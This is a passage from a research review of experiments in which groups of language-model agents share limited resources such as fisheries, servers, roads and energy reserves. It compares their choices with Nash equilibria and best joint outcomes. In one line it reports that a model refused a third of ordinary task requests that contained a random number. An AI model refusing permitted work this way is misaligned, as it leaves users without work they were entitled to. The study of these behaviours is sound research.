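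These results depend heavily on shared exploration, in which all agents try the same action at each step. The agents then learn what a single program would learn by choosing for the whole group, and Bharadwaj and colleagues get the same 120 tons by solving the game directly as a one-agent problem. A developer that runs every agent on a resource could therefore use the method without knowing how the resource behaves. Companies that run separate agents would first have to agree on the algorithm and the random seed.

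An outsider that never cooperates would take advantage of the group and also disrupt its learning. A Kant-Q agent learns about an action only when everyone takes it, so it would get no information about the actions the outsider avoids. Its choice would then depend on the random initial values in its table. The paper suggests having agents test whether the others are Kantian and switch to best responses if they aren't, but it doesn't build such a test.

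### Kantian prompts for language models

A prompt can instruct a language model to ask the Kantian question, with no special training. Samoylenko tried this in a game based on several agents sharing one machine's limited computing resources. Some agents were told to maximise their own payoff, and others were given Kantian instructions. The results suggest that language models can reproduce Kantian reasoning, "although with several qualifications", and that it may be useful when many agents run together. The outcome depended on how the prompt specified the Kantian agent, and in some cases weaker models appeared to do better than stronger ones.

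Given the theory, some sensitivity to wording is to be expected. A model told to act as all agents should act has to decide what acting alike means. It could mean making the same number of requests, using the same share of a quota or cutting current use by the same percentage. These rules are equivalent for identical agents that start from the same level of use, but they favor different agents when quotas or current use differ.

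## Experiments on how much AI agents take

An experiment on a shared resource can compare the amount agents take with the Nash equilibrium amount and the amount that would be best for the group. A difference is harder to explain than to measure, because agents that take less than the equilibrium amount may be making errors, giving weight to others' losses, holding back to avoid retaliation, or following a cue in the prompt.

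### The human baseline and the first language-model groups

The pool game follows a design that Walker, Gardner and Ostrom used with people in *Rent dissipation in a limited-access common-pool resource* (1990). "Rent" here means the surplus a group could earn from the resource, which the group dissipates by overusing it.

Montero-Porras and colleagues take their human baseline for the pool game from a 2025 experiment that some of them also worked on. In the first round, 100 people took an average of 14.42 units each, which is more than halfway from the equilibrium of 18.4 to the best joint use of 11.5. A group whose members all took 14.42 units would earn 94% of the best total.

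The average of 14.42 units alone can't show whether these people cared about one another or chose at random. Agents that count half the harm they do would take 14.2 units. Agents that choose at random take 15 on average, but 100 of them would average 14.42 or less about a quarter of the time.

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues released GovSim, a simulation in which groups of language-model agents share a renewable resource such as a fishery. Most groups failed to preserve it. Other researchers have since repeated the test in different languages and added punishment. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) point out in *Draining the Energy Commons* that this work left open how far the agents' behaviour departs from a feasible outcome that sustains the resource, and which benchmark should define that departure. A group of selfish agents might destroy a fishery because each gains by doing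 so, or because they plan badly and all lose.

Their own study therefore calculates what self-interested agents and a joint planner would do in the same environment. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) increased the group size from a handful of agents to as many as 256. The studies differ in where the selfish equilibrium lies, which affects how much we can conclude from their results.

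| Study | Agents sharing the resource | Rounds | Selfish equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montero-Porras and colleagues | 4 | 1 | Interior: 18.4 units out of 30 |
| Kumar and colleagues | 10 in the main version | 5 | Corner: the maximum of 10 |
| Huang and colleagues | 5 | 5 | Corner: the maximum of 8 |
| Willis and colleagues | 4 to 256 | 20 | Corner: agents have only two choices |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | 4 | 24 | Approximate, found by computer search |

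### One sentence in the prompt

The pool game should give the clearest evidence, because its equilibrium is interior, so agents can err in either direction. Montero-Porras and colleagues tested seven models: four versions of GPT-5, Llama 3.3, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. Each model chose once, without feedback or information about the others. The researchers read the probability that the model assigned to each number instead of collecting repeated answers, and they switched off step-by-step reasoning in the GPT models.

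The study mainly examines the effect of a pre-filled number. The prompt gave the agent's extraction as, say, 18, and included a sentence that allowed the agent to change it. The table shows how likely each model was to take the pre-filled amount under two versions of that sentence, a neutral one that described the value as pre-selected and open to change, and a permissive one that told the agent to select whatever number it preferred.

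| Model | 18 pre-filled, neutral | 18 pre-filled, permissive | 26 pre-filled, neutral | 26 pre-filled, permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.90 | – |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.5 | – | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.49 |

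When 18 is pre-filled and the sentence is neutral, Llama 3.3 appears to play the Nash equilibrium. Under the permissive sentence, it never takes 18. The theory gives no reason to take 26, so an agent that takes it is probably following the default, and GPT-5.1 does so almost every time. The permissive wording makes the models less likely to take the pre-filled number, whether it is the cooperative 11 or a harmful one, so it doesn't make them more careful about the resource.

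Pre-filled defaults changed the models' take by as much as the differences the experiment would need to detect. Compared with no default, pre-filling 11 lowered their average take by 5.5 units, and pre-filling 23 raised it by 3.3. The gap of 8.9 units between the two is larger than the 6.9 units that separate the equilibrium from the best joint use. The defaults affected people only a little less. People took 12.9 units with 11 pre-filled and 19.8 with 23 pre-filled, a gap of 6.9, although for people the effect faded in later rounds.

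The models' behaviour without a default is less clear. Among the six values that the researchers later used as defaults (0, 11, 18, 23, 26 and 30), three models were most likely to take 30 and four were most likely to take 0. These probabilities can be tiny, so this is weak evidence of a split between greedy and selfless models. Pre-filling 30 raised GPT-5.4's probability of taking 30 by 0.95, so it was at most 0.05 before. None of the other five values was more likely, so at least 70% of the model's choices must have fallen outside the six.

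The instructions also make the best joint use easier to find than the equilibrium. They include a table of the group's earnings at totals of 20, 40, 60 and so on, with the highest earnings at 40. A model that picks that row and divides the total by four takes 10 units, close to the best joint use, without considering anyone's losses. Finding the equilibrium of 18.4 takes a calculation that the table doesn't provide.

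The same models also played a game about giving. Four agents each start with 50 units and can contribute up to 30. If the contributions total at least 60, everyone keeps the rest of their money. Otherwise, everyone keeps only a tenth of it. If three agents give 15, the fourth ends up with 35 by giving 15 and 5 by giving nothing, so giving 15 is the best response even for a selfish agent. Everyone giving nothing is also an equilibrium, since no agent can reach 60 alone. An agent that contributes 15 may therefore be selfish and expect the others to contribute too.

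In this game, under the neutral sentence, defaults hardly affected GPT-5.4, which had often followed them in the pool game, while Llama 3.3 followed them almost completely. Testing one model in one game with one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how much it will take elsewhere.

### Games in which the maximum is the equilibrium

In Huang and colleagues' test, five agents that produce images, text, video, code and speech share a server with 20 units of computing power per round. Each agent requests between 2 and 8 units. If the requests total more than 20, the server multiplies every request by (20/total)², so the agents together receive fewer than 20 units and the rest is wasted.

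If all five agents request 4 units of computing power, each receives 4. If one agent then raises its request to 8, it receives 5.6, while the other four drop to 2.8 each. An agent gets the most by requesting 8, whatever the others request. In the equilibrium, all five request 8 and each receives 2, the same amount as if they had all requested the minimum.

The agents played five rounds under each of three prompts. One told them to put their own task quality ahead of avoiding overload, another reversed the order, and the third gave both goals without ranking them. Overload was worst under the first prompt but persisted under the other two, even though the agents received a report after every round on how much the server had cut. Huang and colleagues attribute this to agents that refused to lower their requests and counted on others to do so.

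The difference between the prompts shows that instructions affect how much agents request. But requests below 8 are weak evidence of restraint, because errors at an upper limit also produce lower requests. Agents that chose at random would request 25 units in total and receive about 3.2 each, well above the equilibrium payoff of 2.

The remaining overload under the second prompt is also only weak evidence of selfishness. The prompt told those agents to put the limit first, so an agent that kept requesting too much was failing at its main goal. With no way to agree on shares, even agents that all wanted to stay within 20 units could have exceeded the limit.

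In Kumar and colleagues' linear game, each agent also takes the maximum at equilibrium, although the best joint use is zero. They tested 41 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. In the main version, each model played 50 five-round games. Only 0.5% of the results came near the best joint use, compared with 64% in a coordination game where agents gain by matching one another's effort.

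This rules out widespread restraint, but it doesn't show that the models played the equilibrium. A group that took 10 units each and a group that chose at random and took 5 would both miss the optimum of zero. Kumar and colleagues give a human baseline of 40–60% of the socially optimal level, but it can't apply to this game because any percentage of zero is zero.

The regression across all six games is more informative about what changes behaviour. It scores play from 0 at the best joint outcome to 1 at the Nash equilibrium. Asking models to reason step by step had no detectable effect. Asking them to consider what the other players were thinking moved play only 0.035 towards the joint optimum, which would be about a third of a unit in the extraction game. Models with ten times as many parameters were only about 0.06 closer to the optimum.

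In another version, agents could give up 1 unit of their own payoff to reduce a teammate's by 2. Kumar and colleagues report that such sanctions cut extraction by 30–60% in experiments with people. The models, however, played about 0.05 further from the joint optimum with sanctions than without, according to the regression. This may be partly because agents couldn't punish the other team. The published prompt also gives the wrong number of players sharing the pool, eight instead of ten.

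### Strategies written in advance

Random error is a less likely explanation when a model writes down its strategy before the game. Willis and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program. Half of the prompts asked for a strategy that served the group, with words such as "altruistic", and half for one that served the agent itself. The resulting 9,216 programs played 20-round games without further help from the models. The researchers discarded programs that crashed but kept those with poor reasoning.

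In the public goods game, each agent either keeps 1 unit or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all the agents. With four agents, a contributor gets back half a unit for the unit it contributes, so in a single round an agent always does better by keeping its unit. If the agents know which round is last, the only equilibrium outcome is that nobody ever contributes.

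Willis and colleagues measured how often each program contributed across every possible history of a seven-round game with three opponents. Claude's programs contributed 68% of the time when the prompt asked for a strategy that served the group and 8% when it asked for a selfish one. The figures were 67% and 9% for GPT, and 39% and 14% for Gemini. Changing one adjective in the prompt usually affected the rate more than changing the model did.

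Many programs based their contributions on what the other players did. Gemini's typical group-serving program contributed only if all three opponents had contributed in the previous round, while the other two models' typical programs required only about one. When Gemini's selfish programs played one another, they still contributed often and kept the group's earnings high. They contributed much more often than the other models' selfish programs in every round except the last, when they were slightly more likely to keep the unit. Random errors and concern for others would both continue in the last round, so this pattern looks more like reciprocity that ends when there is nothing left to gain from it.

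Willis and colleagues then simulated what might happen if users copied one another. Each of 512 users had a model and an attitude, and tended to copy both from a user who earned more. The table shows group earnings after 2,000 rounds of copying, on a scale from 0% (the worst possible total) to 100% (the best). The last two columns show the score if no agent ever cooperated.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 | No cooperation, groups of 4 | No cooperation, groups of 64 |
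|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 14% | 24% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 0% | 0% |

In the public goods game, this score equals the share of agents who contribute. It was 65% in small groups and 4% in large ones, where the equilibrium predicts behavior almost exactly. With 64 agents, a contributor gets back only 0.03 of the unit it contributes. Small groups also favor cooperation because they more often consist entirely of cooperative agents, who then earn more than agents in other groups and attract imitators.

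In the collective risk game, by contrast, the best joint outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Each agent gives up 1 unit if it contributes, and everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes. When exactly half contribute, a contributor that stopped would save 1 but lose 2. There is also an equilibrium in which nobody contributes. Groups of 64 therefore did poorly because they failed to coordinate on the better equilibrium. They scored slightly below what they would have with no cooperation, because some agents contributed but too few to reach the threshold.

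In the common-pool game, agents take either a modest or a double share of a stock that regrows. If everyone takes the double share in the first round, the stock is gone for good. Programs written to serve the group could prevent this. When all agents used such programs, Claude's and GPT's earned most of the possible total at every group size, but Gemini's reached only about 50% in groups of 64. The predicted collapse to 15% under copying therefore depends mainly on which instructions users would choose, and also on how strongly they respond to differences in earnings. Larger groups carried more risk at every setting Willis and colleagues tried.

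### Taking more than self-interest recommends

In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' study, agents took more than a patient selfish agent would. Four copies of one model each managed a household that produced and used electricity. Each household needed 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night and had a surplus of 7.25 kWh from the day. It could draw the remaining 2.75 kWh from a shared reserve, which came to 11 kWh for all four households. The agents could also use less electricity, and the public grid supplied whatever the reserve couldn't.

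The reserve held up to 60 kWh and started at 30, where it regrew fastest. The researchers varied only the speed of regrowth. In the prompt, they told agents to keep their own household supplied throughout the run and warned them that heavy use could reduce the reserve's later capacity. They didn't ask the agents to cooperate, and the agents couldn't communicate.

The table shows how far the reserve fell below half of its capacity on average, from 0 if it never did to 1 if it was always empty. The last two columns are for selfish agents whose behavior was calculated using a discount factor of 0.95 or 0.90.

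| Fastest regrowth per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 | Selfish, 0.95 | Selfish, 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 kWh | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 |

The models preserved the reserve when regrowth could cover the households' demand, but drained it when regrowth fell short. With the slowest regrowth, the reserve ran empty in 29 of 30 runs, even though the shortfall was only 1.83 kWh per round, less than 5% of the 40 kWh the households used each night. A joint planner would have kept the reserve healthy in every condition, and so would selfish agents with a discount factor of 0.95.

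Concern for others can't explain why the groups used so much, since it would have led them to use less. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe the groups as behaving like impatient optimisers, because the results resemble those for a discount factor of 0.90. They add that poor planning, a partial understanding of regrowth or a failure to coordinate could produce the same results.

The agents' apparent impatience may also reflect a reasonable guess about how long the test would last. If the discount factor is read as the chance of another round, 0.95 means 20 rounds on average and 0.90 means 10. The agents didn't know that the run would last 24 rounds, and an agent that expected it to stop after about ten would have had little reason to save.

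An even simpler explanation is that the agents always asked the reserve for their full 2.75 kWh. Together they would then request 11 kWh, or 1.20 times the slowest regrowth rate. In the first 12 rounds, requests averaged 1.21 times that rate across the three models, although individual models ranged from 1.04 to 1.48. The same rule would leave the reserve intact when regrowth is fast, so an intact reserve under those conditions doesn't show that the agents were managing it.

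More reasoning helped only one model. With the slowest regrowth, it reduced Gemini's shortfall from 0.46 to 0.10, but GPT's and Grok's didn't improve.

The selfish benchmark is approximate. It covers only rules that use constant fractions, such as always requesting 80% of what a household lacks, and a result qualifies if no other rule found in the search improves an agent's payoff by more than about 5%. The benchmark also treats a unit of grid electricity as twice as bad as a unit of reduced use, which is the researchers' numerical version of an instruction the agents received in words. An agent that disliked cutting its use more than this weighting assumes would draw more from the reserve without being any less patient.

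The immediate damage was limited. With the slowest regrowth, the grid had to supply 17 to 40 kWh over a whole run, at most about 4% of the households' nightly needs. But over 90% of that supply came in the second half of the run, and an empty reserve no longer regrows by itself, so a longer run would have been worse.

### From games to working teams

To test whether these games predict how agents behave at work, Kumar and colleagues had the same 41 models write scientific reports. Four teams of two or three agents analysed a dataset in sequence and paid for their tokens from a common budget of $0.50 to $10. If the budget ran out, the report stayed unfinished. Another model then scored each report from 0 to 1 on accuracy, quality and completeness.

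In the extraction game, models that took one standard deviation more wrote reports whose accuracy was 0.065 lower, but the quality score was 0.65 higher, a very large difference on this scale. In the version with sanctions, by contrast, taking more went with slightly higher accuracy and a quality score 0.52 lower.

Such large opposite effects from two nearly identical games may be unreliable. Models that take a lot in one version probably do so in the other, which makes the two effects hard to separate in a regression. A model one standard deviation higher in both would score 0.13 higher on quality and 0.05 lower on accuracy, which are much smaller differences.

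The most consistent result came from a team-production game, in which agents withdraw units from a shared pool to do their part of a job. Models that withdrew more wrote reports that scored worse on all three measures. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of conserving resources. But the group does best when everyone withdraws 6 units, and the job fails if everyone withdraws 5, so low withdrawals can be a refusal to contribute rather than restraint.

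Kumar and colleagues present all these links as associations, not causes. They control for model size and for scores on three standard tests, but with only 41 models, other differences between the models could still produce the pattern. A full set of games takes about 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 for a typical report, so the games may be useful for screening models even if the reason for the link is unclear.

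### Familiar games and simulated resources

Many of these games probably appear in models' training data, so a model might recognise the textbook problem and repeat a familiar answer, either the equilibrium or the lesson against over-extraction. Kumar and colleagues' standard prompt opens with the name "Common-Pool Resource Game" and ends with a warning that over-extraction depletes the pool for everyone. An alternative prompt without the name gave similar results on average, so the name is unlikely to explain them. However, the alternative prompt still described the same game and explained that withdrawals reduce everyone's share.

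The energy study is less exposed to this problem because its rules match no standard textbook exercise. The agents also did worst in that study, relative to their own interests. It is unclear whether the unfamiliar setting or the complexity of the task caused this, since there is only one study of this kind.

Most of the models were small or inexpensive versions, and Willis and colleagues used low reasoning effort to limit costs. Larger models might plan further ahead, but they might also be better at exploiting others. In the energy study, Gemini improved and the other two models did not, so the results don't clearly show which effect would be stronger.

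Agents in these experiments also lost nothing outside the simulation. The token budget in the science task came closest to a real constraint, but all the teams there shared one goal, and the measured outcome was the report, not each agent's token use. Evidence about real conflicts is mostly anecdotal. Willis and colleagues mention small code-hosting sites that went offline because AI companies' crawlers overloaded them. To compare such a case with an equilibrium, we would need to know what each extra page was worth to the crawler's operator.

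## Experiments on whether AI agents spread their demand

In the previous experiments, agents wasted a resource by asking for too much of it. They can also waste it by all asking in the same place, so that one server rejects jobs while another is idle. To avoid this, the agents have to make different choices, which is difficult for copies of one model that read the same prompt.

### Why identical agents need to differ

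The best-known example is the El Farol bar problem, which W. Brian Arthur introduced in 1994. As *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes it, people enjoy the bar only if attendance stays below a threshold, and they know only past attendance when they decide whether to go. A forecast that everyone believes proves wrong, because if all expect an empty bar, all go and fill it. Arthur gave each simulated agent several simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the opposite of last week". Attendance hovered near the threshold, with considerable swings. In the *minority game*, which *AI-Farol* (2026) presents as a simplified version, an odd number of agents choose between two options, and those who pick the less popular one win.

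In the smallest game of this kind, two agents choose left or right, and each earns 1 if they choose differently and 0 if they match. The game has two pure equilibria, in which one agent chooses left and the other chooses right. Both are *asymmetric*, meaning that the agents behave differently, and both give each agent the maximum of 1. The game also has a *symmetric* equilibrium, in which each agent picks left half the time. It is *mixed*, because the agents randomise, and each earns only 1/2 on average.

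Two copies of a program with the same input can't play an asymmetric equilibrium, because they have no way to determine which copy goes left. If the program is deterministic, they always match and earn nothing. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) studies the same problem with n identical agents that must all choose different options from a list of n. It proves that they succeed exactly as often as they can agree on an order of play from random bits that each generates and shares. Four agents that choose at random without sharing bits all pick different options in only 9% of attempts. If each shares ten random bits, they can agree on an order more than 99% of the time.

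The mixed equilibrium doesn't need roles, but it is a fragile prediction. Both options have the same expected payoff in it, so no agent gains by randomising at the required rate. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that it also assumes agents randomise independently.

### Nine jobs and two servers

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, simulated 16 agents that each had one job to finish before a deadline. Server A had failed and recovered, but a delayed status report still listed it as down. Server A could now process six jobs a round, and server B could process two. When a server received more requests than it could process, it processed a random selection of them.

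The researchers scripted the first three rounds so that every group started from the same point, with nine agents' jobs unfinished and one round left. All nine agents then received the same prompt, which contained an instruction to complete their own job and a record showing that A had just served a request.

| Requests to A | Requests to B | Jobs completed | Chance of success at A | Chance of success at B | Switch that would help one agent |
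|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 6 | 67% | – | From A to B |
| 8 | 1 | 7 | 75% | 100% | From A to B |
| 7 | 2 | 8 | 86% | 100% | None |
| 6 | 3 | 8 | 100% | 67% | From B to A |

If every agent sends a request, the only split that is a Nash equilibrium has two agents going to server B and seven to the other. This split also uses the full capacity of both servers, so self-interest doesn't conflict with the group's interest. But there are 36 possible pairs of agents that could go to B, and identical agents have no means of picking one pair.

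In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each agent chooses A with probability 0.81, and the group completes 7.29 jobs on average. The best common probability is 0.74, which gives 7.40 jobs. Ignoring the effect on others therefore reduces the group's average by only 0.11 jobs, whereas the lack of assigned roles reduces it by 0.6.

The agents did much worse than either benchmark. When shown a description of how A could recover and its record of success, all nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A in each of 24 groups, so each group completed only six jobs. This was not an equilibrium, because an agent that expected the others to choose A should have chosen B, where success was certain. That switch would also have let the group complete a seventh job.

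When Ezaki and colleagues added the number of remaining jobs to the prompt, every Haiku agent still chose A. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna didn't improve on average either, because the number reduced crowding with one layout of the status report and increased it with another. The number's absence from the original prompt is therefore a weak defence of the agents. A better defence is that A is the right choice if all copies must choose the same option, since nine requests to B would complete only two jobs. Identical agents can improve on this only by randomising or by finding some difference between them.

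A later test covered five models, with 24 groups each. Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 all sent at least 98% of their requests to A. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made the opposite mistake, sending 68% to the small server and completing 4.88 jobs. These results depend on the prompt's layout. In an earlier test with a shorter status report, Luna sent 74% of its requests to A and completed 7.33 jobs, close to the most that agents choosing independently can complete.

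Crowding is also harmless when there is enough room or time. When only six jobs remained, or when the agents had one more round, Haiku still sent everything to A and lost nothing.

### Giving agents different numbers

The researchers then added a random number between 0 and 1 to each prompt, without saying what it was for. In one condition, all nine agents in a group saw the same number, and in another they saw different ones. The two conditions used the same prompts, grouped differently. The table shows the average number of jobs completed.

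| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Different numbers helped Sol and Gemini a great deal. Luna's small gain could be due to chance, and the numbers did not affect Haiku. Opus took part only in a simpler comparison, where it refused a third of the requests that contained a number.

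In a separate test, Sol never chose B when its number was below 0.7, and it chose B two thirds of the time when the number was higher. A few agents therefore went to B when their numbers differed, while the whole group moved together when they shared a number. Sol sent almost the same share of requests to A in both conditions, 74% with shared numbers and 73% with different ones, but the group completed two more jobs when the numbers differed.

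An explicit rule worked for Haiku too. When the prompt told agents with numbers below 0.22 to use B and the rest to use A, Haiku and Sol followed it exactly and completed 7.46 jobs. When the prompt left the rest free to choose, Haiku completed 7.33 jobs, but Luna's completed jobs fell from 6.25 to 5.25 because many of its free agents also used B.

Even if every agent follows such a rule, the two servers won't reliably fill, because the number of agents with low draws varies. With independent draws, the long-run average can't exceed 7.40 jobs. Reaching eight every time requires someone to assign the roles, or an arrangement in which one agent's move to B makes another agent less likely to move there.

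### One warning on two roads

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, by the same three researchers (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), tests a case where the equilibrium is also the best joint use. A trip takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers on the chosen road, so an even split between the two roads gives everyone a 60-minute trip. This split is a Nash equilibrium because a driver who switches only makes the other road more crowded, and no other split has a lower average. Any average above 60 minutes therefore comes from failing to reach the equilibrium.

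Fifty copies of GPT-5.4 mini played 60 rounds per run, with ten runs for each of four kinds of daily message. Each copy always had access to its own recent travel times.

| Daily message | Agents choosing the road that was emptier the day before | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96 |
| Both roads' travel times | 69% | 71 |
| A tip naming the emptier road | 54% | 64 |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 4% | 95 |

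Without a message, almost everyone moved to the emptier road and filled it, so the crowd changed roads every day. With the warning, almost everyone avoided the emptier road because they expected others to go there. In both cases, travel took about as long as if everyone had been put on one road. Choosing by coin flip would have given a travel time of 60.8 minutes.

The crowded state under the warning isn't an equilibrium. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent on the crowded road could cut its travel time from 95.2 minutes to 26.4 by switching alone. The agents were delayed every day and still didn't switch, and none of the ten groups left the crowded state when the researchers extended the runs to 100 rounds.

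Warning only some of the agents reduced the average travel time. In groups of 20 where the unwarned agents saw travel times, the average was 71 minutes with no agents warned, 65 with five warned and 95 with all warned. The warned agents avoided the emptier road while the others tended to favour it, so the two tendencies partly cancelled out.

The size of the effect depended on the model. The warning added about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither model got stuck on one road. Reasoning before answering reduced GPT-5.4 mini's time under the warning from 91.5 minutes to 70–75 minutes. But GPT-6 Luna, reasoning at its default setting, got stuck in all ten runs, including the five that had only the tip.

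People handled the same messages far better. Twelve rooms of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes with either the travel times or the warning, while groups of 20 GPT agents averaged 73 minutes with the travel times and 96 with the warning. A group of 20 choosing by coin flip would also average 62 minutes, so people could have reached this average without solving the game. Some people usually took the emptier road and others usually avoided it throughout the session. Of the 100 agents that received the warning, 98 took the emptier road less than 10% of the time.

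The comparison isn't exact, because the people earned bonuses for short trips and played at a different time. All the agents were also prompted to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to second-guess the tip.

When people and agents shared the roads under the warning, people learned to use the road that the agents avoided.

| AI agents among 20 players | People's average minutes | Agents' average minutes | Overall average minutes |
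|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |

With ten agents, the overall average trip time is almost as good as in a group of only people, but the agents' trips take 9 minutes longer than the people's. A user who sends an agent into such a system would bear that delay.

### Shared inputs and matching errors

Agents that all want the same result can also fail to spread their demand. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, asked groups of four agents to decide separately whether to take part in a task. The group's loss was the squared difference between the share taking part and a target of one third. Every agent had the goal of minimizing this loss, so there was no externality to ignore.

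The prompts contained an identifier, a long random number like those software uses to label records. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to use it as a source of randomness, taking part if it fell in the lowest third of its possible range. This gives about the right participation rate over many identifiers.

When each agent had its own identifier, the average loss was between 0.04 and 0.05, slightly below the 0.056 expected from independent draws. When all four agents shared one identifier, they took part about as often on average, but 91% of Sol's groups and 88% of Gemini's were unanimous, compared with the 19% and 22% expected from independent choices. The loss rose to about 0.2, nearly twice the loss if no agent ever took part.

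When the prompt contained no identifier, Sol's groups were unanimous 39% of the time, close to the 33% expected from independent choice, so identical prompts alone didn't cause the unanimity. The agents needed something in the prompt to base their choice on, and they all used it the same way. Telling them to randomise independently reduced unanimity, but 61% of Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous.

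Agents can also fail to spread their demand when their identifiers differ. Some common formats begin with the time of creation, so identifiers made in the same millisecond start with the same digits. The agents' identifiers all fell in the lowest third of the range, and at least 93% of agents took part. The agents made matching choices because their identifiers were nearly equal.

Using models from different companies may not do much to spread demand. Given the same identifiers, Sol and the Gemini models made the same choice 91% to 95% of the time, compared with 53% expected by chance. This comparison was exploratory, and the researchers didn't test mixed groups. Luna followed the identifiers less closely, and only 33% of the Luna groups whose agents shared an identifier were unanimous.

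The way a prompt describes the situation also affects whether agents synchronize. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026), by Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, agents on a circle read a description of the others' positions and chose whether to move. GPT agents synchronized when the description gave numerical summaries but not when it gave histograms. Claude agents did the reverse when they were more strongly coupled to one another.

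More information about other agents can also increase crowding. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small model, qwen2.5:7b, play the El Farol bar game and varied how many of the others' past choices each copy could see. The group's payoff tended to fall as the copies saw more, though not with every increase. Agents that see the same crowd tend to avoid it at the same time, which leaves the bar too empty one round and too full another. In games where agents gain by agreeing, more information tended to help or make no difference.

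### A crossover at half capacity

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, reports that more sophisticated agents improve collective outcomes when capacity is plentiful and worsen them when it is scarce. Seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a resource that can serve between one and six of them. If demand exceeds capacity, the agents that held back win the round. Otherwise, the agents that used the resource win.

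The study compares five levels of sophistication.

| Level | What the agents are |
|---|---|
| 1 | Coin flips, with the chance of use set to capacity divided by seven |
| 2 | Identical models that adapt to results |
| 3 | Different models that don't adapt |
| 4 | Different models that adapt |
| 5 | As level 4, but the agents also form groups |

When capacity was below about half the number of agents, level 1 had the fewest overloads. Above that point, levels 4 and 5 had almost none. Further tests with 11 and 15 agents gave the same crossover point.

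The language models play a small part in these results. They have 124 to 410 million parameters, and each only predicts the next number in a list of past demand. Level 1 contains no language model, and Johnson calculates level 2 from a formula. External code compares each model's forecast with the capacity, sets how far an agent follows or opposes that forecast, and runs the rules for forming groups at level 5. The study therefore doesn't show that language models form groups on their own.

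The crossover may have a simpler cause than the groups. At levels 4 and 5, the agents' tendencies to follow their forecasts start evenly spread between always following and always opposing. If the forecasts are similar, followers and opponents cancel out, and about half the agents use the resource regardless of its capacity. The table shows how often seven agents would overload the resource if each decided by coin flip.

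| Capacity | Chance of use set to capacity divided by seven | Chance of use always one half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The overload rates for these two sets of coins cross between capacities of 3 and 4, again at a ratio of about 0.5, even though coins have no intelligence and form no groups. With a capacity of 1, Johnson's level-5 agents overloaded the system 91.5% of the time, close to the 94% for fair coins. Forming groups did reduce overloads by 11.9 percentage points at a capacity of 2.

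Counting only overloads also makes levels 4 and 5 look better than they are when capacity is plentiful. Johnson notes that about three or four level-5 agents still use the resource then, so some capacity is wasted. The advice to choose cheap agents when capacity is scarce has a similar weakness, because those agents decide at random whether to use the resource, with a probability that someone has already set to the right value.

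### Do larger models crowd more?

Johnson cites a companion study, Mori and Johnson (2026), *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, as evidence that small model size doesn't explain the overloading. The study used commercial models, and its comparison of model sizes had four agents and a capacity of two. Larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, while smaller ones such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 53.8%. Agents that chose by coin flip would overload it in 31% of rounds.

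Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled, because the runs also differed in the personalities the prompts assigned and in how the agents explored. Those differences could easily matter more than size. In groups of three large models with a capacity of one, overloads ranged from 25% when the prompt described the agents as cautious to 89% when it described them as optimistic.

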